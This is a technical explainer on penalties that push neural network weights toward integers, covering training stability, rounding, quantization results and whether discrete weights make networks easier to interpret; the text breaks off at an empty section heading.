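# Penalties that push neural network weights toward integers: interpretability, training instability and scheduling

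## Background: trained weights, penalties and rounding

Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's final output useful, and normally leaves each weight at a non-integer value such as 0.3718. An integer-seeking penalty is an extra term in the quantity that training reduces. It is lowest when the weights are integers, so they tend to settle at values such as −1, 0 or 2. Engineers who compress networks call the change from continuous to discrete weights quantization; it is also called digitization.

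### Training a single weight

The task loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, before any penalty enters. For a network with a single weight w, a simple task loss is

L(w) = (a/2)(w − c)²

This is a bowl with its lowest point at w = c, where c is determined by the training data. Let c = 2.4 and a = 4.

Gradient descent finds the bottom by repeatedly moving the weight against the slope of the loss:

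new w = w − η · L′(w) = w − ηa(w − c)

η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Each step multiplies the distance from c by (1 − ηa). With η = 0.1 that factor is 0.6, and a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.96, then 1.54, then 1.88, approaching 2.4. With η = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and the same weight moves to 5.76, then −2.30, getting further from 2.4 with each step.

The curvature determines which of these happens. It is the second derivative of the loss, here L″(w) = a, and measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard derivation showing that gradient descent on such a bowl diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η. A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the direction with the highest curvature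 limits the step size. In the paper's two-weight example, the curvatures are 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09 but diverges along the high-curvature direction with a step size of 0.11.

Practitioners mostly don't stay well below the limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200, the largest curvature climbed to about 200 and hovered there. The loss went up and down over short stretches but still fell over long ones. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains that training does not diverge because the oscillation along the steepest direction lowers the curvature in that direction. Both results are for descent on the whole training set at once. With the small random batches of ordinary practice, the curvature does not settle at a fixed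 value, although step size and batch size still influence it heavily. A penalty with curvature of its own may therefore be added to training that is already close to the limit.

Most practitioners use a refinement of gradient descent. The best known is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined by the update

new w = w − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent slopes and v is a running average of their squares, both corrected for having started at zero. The step size is α, with a default of 0.001, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because the slope appears in both the numerator and the denominator, multiplying the loss by 100 barely changes the step. The step also rarely exceeds α by much, so at the default setting a weight that sits on an integer needs roughly 500 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next one.

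*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most commonly used optimisers of its kind. Muon, a newer method, has become more widely used since 2025 for the large weight matrices of language models.

### What a penalty does to training

A penalty, or regulariser, is a function R(w) that rewards some property of the weights. Training then reduces the sum

L(w) + λR(w)

where the penalty weight λ sets how much R counts against the task loss. The oldest common example is weight decay, with R(w) = w²/2, which rewards small weights. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, works out its effect on the one-weight bowl: the weight no longer settles at c but at ac/(a + λ). With the numbers above and λ = 1, it settles at 1.92 instead of 2.4, and the task loss there is 0.46 instead of zero. The curvature of the sum is also higher, 5 instead of 4, so the largest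 stable step size falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Both effects matter for integer penalties too, which can have much sharper bends than this one.

A penalty on a single weight with one best value can only worsen the fit, but a network with many weights may have many settings that fit equally well. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, studied networks with more weights than the training examples can determine. The settings that fit the data perfectly form what they call a valley, and the data contain no information for choosing among the points on its floor. An arbitrarily small weight decay selects the point with the smallest weights. In a test on converting English spelling to pronunciation, with about 8,400 weights, Krogh and Hertz used a penalty weight of only 0.00008 and still got clearly lower error on new words. They also remark that the added term could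 take infinitely many other forms. Integer penalties are used with a similar hope that, if many settings do the task equally well, a weak push might select one near integers. Krogh and Hertz's argument doesn't guarantee that the valley floor contains such a point.

Under plain gradient descent, adding λw²/2 to the loss is equivalent to shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, provided one adjusts λ for the step size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that this equivalence fails for Adam. Adam divides the penalty's slope by the same √v as the task's slope, so the penalty has less effect on a weight with a history of large slopes. Their alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage outside the division, and it cut test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms. Adam applies the same division to any penalty inside the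 loss, so one value of λ can push one weight strongly and another weakly.

The reasons for using weight decay have partly changed, and some of its effects are not obvious from its formula. Apte describes its main benefits in large language models, which are trained on far more data than they have weights, as steadier training and lower final loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger decay during pretraining makes a model easier to adapt afterwards, though it sometimes worsens the model's score before adaptation.

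### Why trained weights are not integers

In the one-weight example, the data determine the best value, 2.4, and no term in the task loss depends on how far the weight is from an integer.

In a full network, the exact weight values are arbitrary in a stronger sense. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If you multiply all of such a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant it adds to the sum) by a positive number k, and divide its outgoing weights by k, the network computes exactly what it did before. An incoming weight of 0.37 can become 1, or 14.2, with no change in behaviour. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this scaling and the other familiar symmetry, swapping neurons within a layer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) covers the general question of how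 far a network's function determines its weights, known as identifiability. In many architectures, networks with different weights can compute the same function.

The weights can vary even more if only the outputs on a particular dataset must stay the same. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured this freedom in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In the second and third hidden layers, moving a layer's weights along between 16% and 64% of the independent directions left the outputs on the data unchanged, as long as the move was too small to switch neurons on or off. In one example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along ordinary ones.

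Rescaling neurons can preserve a network's outputs, but it will not make all the weights integers. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons with 100 incoming weights each has 10,000 weights but only 100 scaling factors, enough to turn one chosen nonzero weight per neuron into an integer. The flat regions offer more room to change the weights, but they preserve outputs only on the data used to find them.

### Rounding after training

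The obvious alternative is to train as usual and round at the end. Post-training rounding replaces each weight by the nearest point of a grid:

Q(w) = s · round(w/s)

where s is the spacing. With s = 1 the grid is the integers themselves. Compression methods usually choose a fractional s for each group of weights and store the integer round(w/s), so the "integers" in a compressed network are integers times a scale.

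Moving one weight a distance Δ from the bottom of its bowl raises the task loss by (a/2)Δ². Rounding 2.4 to 2 therefore costs 0.32 in the running example. With several weights the costs interact, and Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, give a two-weight case in which the loss rises in proportion to

Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂

Suppose the weights are 2.4 and 1.4. Rounding both to the nearest integer shifts each by −0.4, and the expression equals 0.48. Rounding the first down and the second up gives shifts of −0.4 and +0.6, and the expression equals 0.28. Rounding the second weight up is better, even though 1 is closer, because its error then partly cancels the error in the first.

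Rounding can greatly change the accuracy of real networks. Nagel and colleagues rounded only the first layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 distinct values. Rounding to nearest gave 52.29% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph benchmark. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.10%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Of 100 random mixtures of up and down, 48 beat rounding to nearest, and the best reached 63.06%. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) reports only 23.99% when all the layers are rounded to nearest.

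Recent language models are also sensitive to how fine the rounding grid is. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) rounded the weights of two small models to the nearest grid point, using one scale for every 64 weights, and tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Bits per weight | Integers in use | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy |
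|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | – | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| 6 | −31 to 31 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 35.1% | about 61.8% |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 25.4% | 26.6% |

The slight gain at 6 bits is unexplained, and Khan and colleagues interpret it only as no loss. The integers become few enough to take in at a glance only at 3 bits, where no useful performance remains. Random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding error damaged the smaller model about as much as the rounding did (38.6% and 33.4% in two draws), so the damage seems to depend mostly on how far the weights move.

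Besides lowering accuracy, rounding made the model answer one question by the position of the options instead of their content. When asked which items would help in a power failure, the original 0.6B model picked flashlights and batteries under all four rotations of the options, while the 4-bit version answered "A" every time.

AdaRound, the method that Nagel and colleagues built on their analysis, improves rounding by learning from a little unlabelled data which weights to round up and which to round down. It kept ResNet18 within 1% of its original accuracy at 4 bits. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) extends the idea to language models, where its method matches established ones at 4 bits and remains usable as an add-on at 3 bits. Rounding can also be part of training. For example, straight-through estimation computes with rounded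 weights while updating hidden continuous ones.

### Cheap weights and readable weights

The first of two reasons to want discrete weights is that they save memory and computing time. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit number, and hardware handles it faster. Naumov, Diril and colleagues (2018), in *On Periodic Functions as Regularizers for Quantization of Neural Networks*, quote peak figures for one Nvidia chip of 130,000 billion operations a second on 8-bit integers and 8,100 billion on 32-bit numbers. They developed their periodic penalties, which repeat along the weight axis and are lowest at every grid point, to get these savings. Most other methods for making weights discrete were developed for the same purpose. Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026), in *WaterSIC*, put the number of algorithms just for rounding after training at "dozens if not hundreds".

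The second reason is interpretability, in a fairly strict sense. A network is interpretable to the extent that a person can state what a weight, a neuron or the whole network computes, and can then check the statement. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the parts that determine whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another identifies which kind, and a later component copies that information to the end of the string. The whole mechanism has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

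To test whether such a circuit explains the model's behavior, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside it at its average value, and the model still did the task. When they disabled the few nodes inside it, performance collapsed. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the text so far. They predicted that longer lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the model did make mistakes on longer lists. The nonzero weights in these models are ordinary real numbers, however, so the work is evidence that having few connections makes a model easier to interpret, but not that having integer weights does.

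A method can make a network faster while doing almost nothing to make it easier to interpret. An 8-bit network keeps its accuracy and runs faster, but each weight can still take 255 different values. Someone trying to work out what a neuron with several hundred such weights computes would probably find this little easier than with the original decimals.

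## Penalties that are lowest at every integer

A penalty that pushes each weight toward its nearest integer has to be low at −1, 0, 1, 2 and every other integer, and higher in between. The smoothest of the common choices is the squared sine:

R(w) = sin²(πw)

It is zero at every integer and peaks at 1 halfway between two integers. Because sin²x = (1 − cos 2x)/2, the term that each weight adds to the loss is

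λ sin²(πw) = (λ/2)(1 − cos 2πw)

which is a cosine wave turned upside down, with one full cycle per integer. Differentiating once gives the slope, and twice the curvature:

slope = λπ sin(2πw)

curvature = 2π²λ cos(2πw)

Between 0 and 0.5 the slope is positive, so gradient descent moves the weight down toward 0. Between 0.5 and 1 the slope is negative, so the weight moves up toward 1. With λ = 1, the slope is 1.85 at w = 0.1, 3.14 at w = 0.25 and zero at w = 0.5. The push is strongest 0.25 away from an integer and falls to zero at the integer and the midpoint. Naumov and colleagues noted that this may make weights slow to leave the midpoint, where the slope is only 0.2 at w = 0.49, and slow to settle at the integer.

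The curvature at an integer is about 19.7 when λ = 1, nearly five times that of the bowl in the running example. At 0.5, midway between two integers, it is −19.7, so the penalty pushes weights on either side apart. The penalty is therefore not convex, and unlike weight decay it has no single lowest point. With N weights, the sum of the squared sines cannot exceed N, and Naumov and colleagues suggest using this maximum to rescale the penalty, which makes λ easier to choose.

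### Other shapes with the same low points

The signed distance d from a weight w to its nearest integer is 0.1 at w = 0.1 and −0.1 at w = 0.9. The hat penalty is the absolute value of d, and its graph is a row of triangles. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2017) used an early version, called decimal weight regularisation, in *Deep Neural Network Capacity*. They wanted to measure a network's capacity by counting the bits its weights need, and rounding changes a weight less when it is near an integer. They give the slope as λ when the fractional part is below 0.5 and −λ when it is above, and set it to zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, where it does not exist. They write the penalty as a 2-norm, the square root of a sum of squares, but the slopes they give are those of a sum of distances. Naumov and colleagues also proposed a hat penalty, scaled to peak at 1. They describe it as "non-continuous", although only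 its slope is discontinuous.

The squared distance, d², is the usual measure of rounding error. *Learning Sparse Low-Precision Neural Networks With Learnable Regularization* (Choi, El-Khamy and Lee, 2018) added the average of d² over all weights to the loss. The penalty's slope, 2λd, grows steadily from each integer to the midpoint, where it abruptly changes sign.

Nguyen, Alexandridis and Mouchtaris, working on speech recognition at Amazon, use a fourth shape. In *Quantization Aware Training with Absolute-Cosine Regularization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, they subtract α|cos(πθw)| from the loss, where α plays the part of λ and θ sets the grid spacing. With θ = 1, the low points are the integers. They present this penalty as a computationally light substitute for the squared distance, which they consider hard to implement because it seems to need a separate parabola for every grid point.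 On an evenly spaced grid, however, one rounding operation finds the nearest point, and Choi and colleagues note that the extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

| Penalty, with λ = 1 | Height at midpoint | Slope at w = 0.1 | Slope at w = 0.25 | Slope at w = 0.5 | Curvature at an integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1 | 1.85 | 3.14 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Hat | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | jumps from 1 to −1 | none (slope jumps from −1 to 1) |
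| Squared distance | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | jumps from 1 to −1 | 2 |
| Absolute cosine | 1 | 0.97 | 2.22 | jumps from 3.14 to −3.14 | 9.87 |

The slope near the integer determines how close a weight gets when the task loss pulls the other way. In the running example, the task loss 2(w − 2.4)² has a slope of −1.6 at w = 2, which pulls the weight up toward 2.4. Suppose each penalty has λ = 2 and the weight starts at 2.4. The hat's slope of 2 exceeds the task's slope everywhere between 2.4 and 2, so the weight settles at exactly 2. The weight settles at 2.04 with the sine, 2.07 with the absolute cosine and 2.2 with the squared distance, because the slopes of these three shrink as the weight approaches 2 until they only balance the task's slope. Part of the difference comes from the penalties' heights. Raising λ to 8 for the squared distance makes it as tall as the sine, and the weight then settles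 at 2.08.

These figures assume very small steps. With ordinary steps, the hat can push a weight past its target, because the push does not weaken near the target. If η = 0.1, λ = 1 and the task loss is flat, a weight at 0.13 moves to 0.03, then to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between these last two values until the step size or λ falls.

Solodskikh, Chikin and colleagues, in *Towards Accurate Network Quantization with Equivalent Smooth Regularizer*, object that the squared distance is steepest near the midpoint between two integers. The penalty then dominates the update and pushes the weight to the closest integer, even if the other would give a lower task loss. The sine penalty, sin²(πw), is nearly flat there, so the task loss can determine which way the weight moves. Little is lost by switching, because sin²(πw) always lies between 4d² and π²d², where d is the distance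 to the nearest integer, so driving either penalty to zero drives the other to zero as well. However, when the two penalties are scaled to the same maximum, the sine pushes less than the squared distance only on weights more than about a third of a unit from an integer, and it pushes harder on weights closer than that.

None of the four shapes depends on which integer suits the task. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ordinary rounding using a weight that may be 0 or 1 and a task loss of 3(w − 0.4)² below 0.4 and (w − 0.4)² above it. The best continuous value is 0.4, which rounds to 0 and gives a loss of 0.48, although 1 would give only 0.36. But their penalty has a positive slope at 0.4, so gradient descent that starts there also moves toward 0. They write that the absolute cosine is "quasi-convex", meaning roughly that it has a single valley, and that this guarantees convergence.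 This is true only within one cycle of the cosine, where the weight is guaranteed only to reach the grid point it started closest to.

### How frequency sets the grid

To fit the scaled grids of compression work, Naumov and colleagues write the sine penalty as

amplitude · sin²(π · frequency · w/c)

where c is the size of the largest weight. The low points lie at multiples of c/frequency, and between −c and c there are 2 · frequency + 1 of them. Frequency 1 gives 3 levels: −c, 0 and c. Frequency 7 gives 15. If c = 0.35 and the frequency is 7, the levels are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 moves toward 0.10, which the compressed network stores as the integer 2. For a format with t bits the matching frequency is 2^(t−1) − 1, so 2 bits correspond to frequency 1, 4 bits to 7 and 8 bits to 127.

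Raising the frequency also makes the penalty steeper. The largest slope is proportional to frequency/c, and the curvature at a grid point is proportional to its square. With c = 1 and amplitude 1, raising the frequency from 1 to 7 increases the largest slope from 3.1 to 22 and the curvature at a grid point from 19.7 to 967. The same λ therefore gives a much stronger penalty on a fine grid than on a coarse one.

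In their speech-recognition experiments, Nguyen and colleagues set α to only 0.005, but for 8 bits they used θ = 128, which makes the slope next to a midpoint πθα, or about 2. After training, between 99.0% and 99.6% of the weights lay within a millionth of a grid point. On the clean test recordings of Librispeech, a public collection of read English, the word error rate rose from 8.68% to 8.70% with 8 bits and 8.90% with 6. These results are weak evidence about grids of three or five values, because the grids tested had spacings of 1/128 and 1/32, so no weight had to move further than 1/64 to reach the nearest point.

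A grid can also leave out zero. Naumov and colleagues describe a squared-cosine version whose low points are shifted by half a step, giving 16 levels instead of 15, with none at 0. This would hurt interpretability, since a weight of exactly zero means that a connection is absent. *SinReQ* (Elthakeb, Pilligundla and Esmaeilzadeh, 2019) allows both versions by giving the sine an adjustable offset and spacing, and the spacing can differ between layers. The paper prints the spacing for b bits as 2^(−b) − 1, which is negative and presumably a misprint. *WaveQ* (Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues, 2020) gives it as 1/(2^b − 1) and makes the period itself a learned parameter.

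SinReQ adds its penalty to two existing methods of training with rounded weights, DoReFa and WRPN, and tests the combinations on five image classifiers at 3, 4 and 5 bits. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, though the gains look modest. With DoReFa at 3 bits, the penalty raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 58.47% to 61.95%, compared with 70.5% for the unrounded network. The paper reports average gains of 2.8 points for DoReFa and 2.1 for WRPN, but the individual results it lists average 1.8 and 1.4.

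A pure sine penalty repeats forever, so it is also zero at integers outside the range of a compressed network's number format. If the format holds only the integers from −7 to 7, a weight of 12 incurs no penalty, and the final rounding then reduces it to 7. Solodskikh and colleagues attribute much of SinReQ's loss of accuracy to this. Their own penalty, QSin, is sin²(πw) inside the allowed range. Outside the range, it is π² times the squared distance to the nearest end. The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature where they meet.

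### "Near an integer" depends on the unit

All these formulas assume that a weight of 1 is a meaningful amount. In a ReLU network it is not, because of the rescaling freedom already described. For two layers with output y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁), a positive factor c cancels because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z):

(W₂/c) · ReLU(cW₁x + cb₁) = (W₂/c) · c · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = y

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the same proof neuron by neuron. Rescaling does change the penalty, even though it leaves the output the same. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 0.4 and one outgoing weight of 2.5. The sine penalties are 0.90 and 1, close to the maximum. Multiplying the incoming weight by c = 2.5 and dividing the outgoing weight by c makes both weights 1, which reduces the total penalty to zero.

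Scaling can also lower the penalty without making the weights more discrete. Suppose the first layer's weights are divided by 100 and the second layer's are multiplied by 100. A first-layer weight of 0.37 becomes 0.0037, and its sine penalty falls from 0.84 to about 0.0001. The second layer's weights scatter over many cycles of the sine, but their average penalty stays around 0.5 however large they get. The first layer now looks almost perfectly digitized, but rounding its weights to integers would set them all to zero and cut the network off from its input.

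Scaling a weight of 0.3718 up by 10,000 gives an integer, 3718, but doesn't make it easier to understand either. An integer weight is informative only if the unit is coarse enough that the weights take only a few different integer values.

Experiments on rounding confirm that the unit matters in practice. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) studied MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, in which some neurons have far larger weights than others in the same layer. If one neuron's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5, an 8-bit grid that covers both rounds all of the second neuron's weights to zero. Nagel and colleagues rescaled each neuron until its largest incoming and outgoing weights were the same size. This left accuracy at full precision unchanged at 71.70%, as the algebra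 predicts, but raised accuracy at 8 bits from 0.11% to 69.91%.

Engineers can also change a language model's weights without changing its function. Many of the model's layers begin with a normalisation step that multiplies each channel by a learned number, its gain. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes how to multiply the gains into the weights that follow and set the gains to 1. *FPTQuant* (2025) covers rotations, which mix the channels and which engineers can merge into the neighbouring weights. Rotating the pair of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), so a model with integer weights and a model without them can be the same function in different coordinates.

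Some parameters have a natural unit. *Quantum Shock and Train-Time Constrained Quantization* (Singh, Rani and Prasad, 2026) applied a periodic penalty to quantum circuits, whose trainable parameters are rotation angles. A full turn returns the circuit to the same physical state, so physics determines the unit and the period, and the designer chooses only how many settings to allow per turn. In simulations of a circuit with 16 angles and 4, 8 or 16 allowed settings, the penalty reduced the average change that rounding caused in the circuit's state. An ordinary weight has no such period, so changing it from 0.1 to 1.1 changes what the network computes, even though the sine penalty is the same at both values.

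### Learning the grid during training

For ordinary weights, the grid spacing has to be chosen. Naumov and colleagues tie it to the largest weight, so one unusually large weight can stretch the grid for all the others. Choi and colleagues instead learn the spacing δ of each layer's grid by gradient descent, along with the weights. The penalty on one weight is then (w − Q(w))², where Q rounds w to the nearest of a fixed number of multiples of δ.

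The grid needs a fixed number of points because on an infinite grid every weight is within δ/2 of a grid point, so training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking δ. With 4 bits the grid has only 16 points, so a tiny δ would leave most weights outside the grid and make the penalty large.

Malchiodi, Ferraretto and Frasca (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Regularizers for Deep Neural Networks Compression*, drop the even spacing too. They argue that trained weights pile up around zero in a bell shape, so an evenly spaced grid puts many of its points where few weights are. Their method has K trainable grid values u₁, …, u_K, and the simpler of its two penalties on a weight is the squared distance to the nearest one:

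min over r of (w − u_r)²

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes in a network, gives a slope for each grid value u_r as well as for each weight. The penalty pulls each weight toward its nearest grid value, and each grid value toward the average of the weights nearest to it.

The squared penalty barely pushes weights that lie between two close grid values. If the values are 0.1 apart, the barrier between them is only 0.05², or 0.0025. The second penalty replaces the square with 1 − exp(−distance), which raises that barrier to about 0.049 and never exceeds 1. Close to a grid value, its slope is nearly constant, as with the hat.

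Malchiodi and colleagues compared learned grids with two fixed grids, built from |sin| and |cos|, on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 with K = 8 or K = 64. Their |sin| has a sharp point at each grid value and is flat at the midpoints, the reverse of the absolute cosine in the speech work. The baseline was a network trained without a penalty, whose weights they then grouped into K clusters and replaced with the cluster averages. Right after this replacement, the penalised networks were up to 3 times as accurate as the baseline on AlexNet and up to 6 times as accurate on VGG16. A few more rounds of training on the shared values removed much of the difference. With K = 8, the penalties still helped on AlexNet, and on VGG16 when they covered every layer. With K = 64, they helped slightly on AlexNet and tied with the baseline on VGG16. Learned grids did slightly better than fixed ones on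 AlexNet and, in most cases, much better on VGG16. These results come from three random seeds and one small image dataset.

They also describe the method as, to their knowledge, the first to train quantization parameters by backpropagation. Choi and colleagues had trained the grid spacing that way in 2018, and their paper discusses an older technique, soft weight sharing, that learns the centres of groups of weights. A learned grid also no longer pushes weights toward integers. The network may end with, for example, eight distinct values, but they may be numbers like 0.0731, and a reader has to look up what each one is.

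### Penalties with two or three targets

Several penalties that look like relatives of the hat are not periodic, because they have only two or three low points. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, built network components meant to learn exact addition and multiplication. The penalty in their addition unit is proportional to

min(|w|, 1 − |w|)

and after every step they clamp each weight to the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range the formula is identical to the hat. Outside it the formula goes wrong, since at w = 2 it equals −1 and keeps falling, so without the clamp the penalty would reward weights for growing without limit. The only possible targets are therefore −1, 0 and 1. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) spells out what they mean in an addition unit: subtract this input, ignore it, or add it. The multiplication unit allows only 0 and 1, for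 leaving an input out of the product or including it.

Compression work also uses penalties that push weights toward two values, mostly variants of (w² − β)², which is lowest at plus and minus the square root of β. With β = 1 and λ = 1, this penalty has a slope of 480 at a weight of 5, pushing it back toward 1, whereas the sine penalty has zero slope there because 5 is an integer. A periodic penalty pulls each weight toward the nearest integer, at most half a grid step away, but doesn't limit how many different integers the network uses. Targets at −1, 0 and 1 limit the network to at most three values, but a weight that the task alone would put at 2.4 then has to move 1.4 to reach the nearest target.

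The choice of unit comes up here too, and Taner, Wang and Studer (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Regularizers*, have a neat way of handling it. For N weights their two-valued penalty is

N · Σw⁴ − (Σw²)²

which is zero exactly when all the weights have the same size, whatever that size is. For the weights 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3 it is zero; change the last one to 0.6 and it is 0.146. Nobody has to choose or train a scale, and a similar formula with higher powers does the same for the three values −α, 0 and α. The scale still affects the strength of the penalty, however. Halving every weight divides the two-valued version by 16, so training can still reduce it by shrinking the weights without bringing their relative sizes any closer together.

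## Why discrete weights may be easier to interpret, and where the argument fails

The hope that discrete weights will make networks easier to interpret combines four claims:

- Discrete weights take fewer bits to describe.
- People find small integers easier to use than long decimals.
- When many weight settings fit the data equally well, a penalty can select a simple one.
- When the weights into a neuron are all close to 0 or 1, a person can read them as a pattern.

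All four have some support, but it comes mostly from linear models and very small networks. It is unclear how much of it applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

### Shorter descriptions

A weight that can only be −1, 0 or 1 takes about 1.58 bits to write down (the base-2 logarithm of 3), compared with 32 for an ordinary weight. Ten thousand such weights take about 16,000 bits instead of 320,000. The principle of minimum description length turns this kind of saving into a training objective. It prefers the model with the lowest total

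|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and |D:H| is the number it takes to describe the data with the model's help. For a network that predicts the next symbol in a string, |D:H| is just the usual task loss in bits. |H| then acts as a penalty, and because both terms are in bits there is no λ to choose.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes fewer bits than 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000. They point out that penalties on the size of weights miss this difference, since a small weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits. An integer penalty discourages those digits, but it doesn't measure description length either. The sine penalty is highest at 1/2,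 one of the shortest fractions to write, and zero at 1,117, which takes more bits.

Abudy and colleagues tested the idea on small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. They started from networks that already solved each task exactly and modified them with a genetic algorithm, a search by random mutation and selection. One task used strings of correctly matched round and square brackets, and its starting network took 579 bits. With |H| as the penalty, the search ended with a network of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the theoretical optimum. With weight decay, it ended with a network of 2,248 bits whose test loss was 21% above the optimum.

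On a simpler task, in which a run of a's precedes an equal run of b's, the task loss did little to keep the weights simple. Starting from an exact solution, gradient descent without a penalty raised the description length of the weights from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the test loss rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum. Gradient descent cannot minimise |H| directly because the number of bits in a fraction has no usable gradient, so Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for differentiable substitutes. An integer penalty is one candidate, although it penalises 1/2 and not 1,117, which takes more bits to encode.

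These experiments are about generalisation. On interpretability, Abudy and colleagues write only that the smaller networks are "potentially simpler to analyze", and they didn't test whether people find them simpler.

One good reason to doubt this argument is that a short description need not be readable. A compressed file of a novel takes fewer bits than the novel, but nobody can read it. The starting network for the bracket task is a milder example. Most of its weights are 1 or −1, with an occasional 3 or 1/3, and some of its units round down or take the remainder after division by 3. It seems to store the open brackets as digits of a number in base 3, so that multiplying by 3 makes room for a new bracket, and dividing by 3 and rounding down removes one. Each weight is about as simple as it could be, but someone who sees a 3 on one connection won't guess that it is part of a stack of brackets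 until they work out what the units around it do.

### Small integers in linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Learning Interpretable Models using Soft Integrity Constraints* (Belahcene, Sokolovska and colleagues, 2020) argues that an expert can apply such a model quickly without a computer if it has only a few weights, all small integers. Medical risk scores work this way.

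Decimal weights can mislead. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs with weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and answers "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. Any two inputs are enough for a "yes", since even the smallest pair sums to 0.51, but no single input is. The rule is therefore "at least two of the three", and all three inputs matter equally, although the weight of 0.02 makes the third look negligible. Weights of 1, 1 and 1, with a "yes" when the sum is at least 2, make the same rule obvious.

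A periodic penalty would not find those weights from this starting point, because 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 all round to 0. Doubling the weights first gives 0.98, 0.98 and 0.04, which round to 1, 1 and 0, so the third input no longer affects the output. No change of scale fixes this, because by the time the third weight is large enough to round to 1, the other two have reached 12. The readable model computes the same function, but its weights are far from the original ones, and a penalty that pulls each weight to its nearest integer cannot reach them.

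Belahcene and colleagues use a different kind of penalty, called Facets:

R(w) = |w| + max(0, |w| − 1) + max(0, |w| − 2) + …

The penalty equals 0, 1, 3 and 6 at the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. It is a straight line between neighbouring integers and gets steeper by 1 at each integer. Unlike the periodic penalties, it is convex and its only minimum is at zero, so it pushes weights toward small integers. A weight settles on an integer when the task loss pulls it away from zero with a strength between the penalty's slopes on either side of that integer.

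In the running example, where the task loss is 2(w − 2.4)², the weight settles at 2 if λ is between 0.53 and 0.8. With λ = 0.3 it settles at 2.175, and with λ = 1 it settles at 1.9. With λ = 3 it settles on an integer again, 1. So Facets gives integers only for some values of λ, and Belahcene and colleagues say that no guarantee is available for general convex losses. They also treat the grid spacing as a separate setting, because multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number leaves its decisions unchanged.

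Finding good settings took a search of 2,400 combinations of penalty strength and spacing on each of eight public datasets. On a mammogram dataset, 236 combinations gave models with only integer weights, and 23 of these were as accurate as the best models with decimal weights. Facets tied for the best accuracy on four of the eight datasets and came within one percentage point of the best on a fifth. On a census dataset, where the search had found few accurate integer models, its accuracy was only 70%, against 82% for the best alternatives.

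Belahcene and colleagues support small integers with a list of reasons, most of them plausible, but none of this work involved users. They present work on real hospital data as a future step.

I expect the advantage to shrink in a deep network, even if users confirmed it for linear models. In a medical score, a weight of 2 might mean "two points if the patient is over 60". In the third layer of a network, it means "twice the output of neuron 41", which helps only someone who already knows what neuron 41 does.

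### Choosing among equally good solutions

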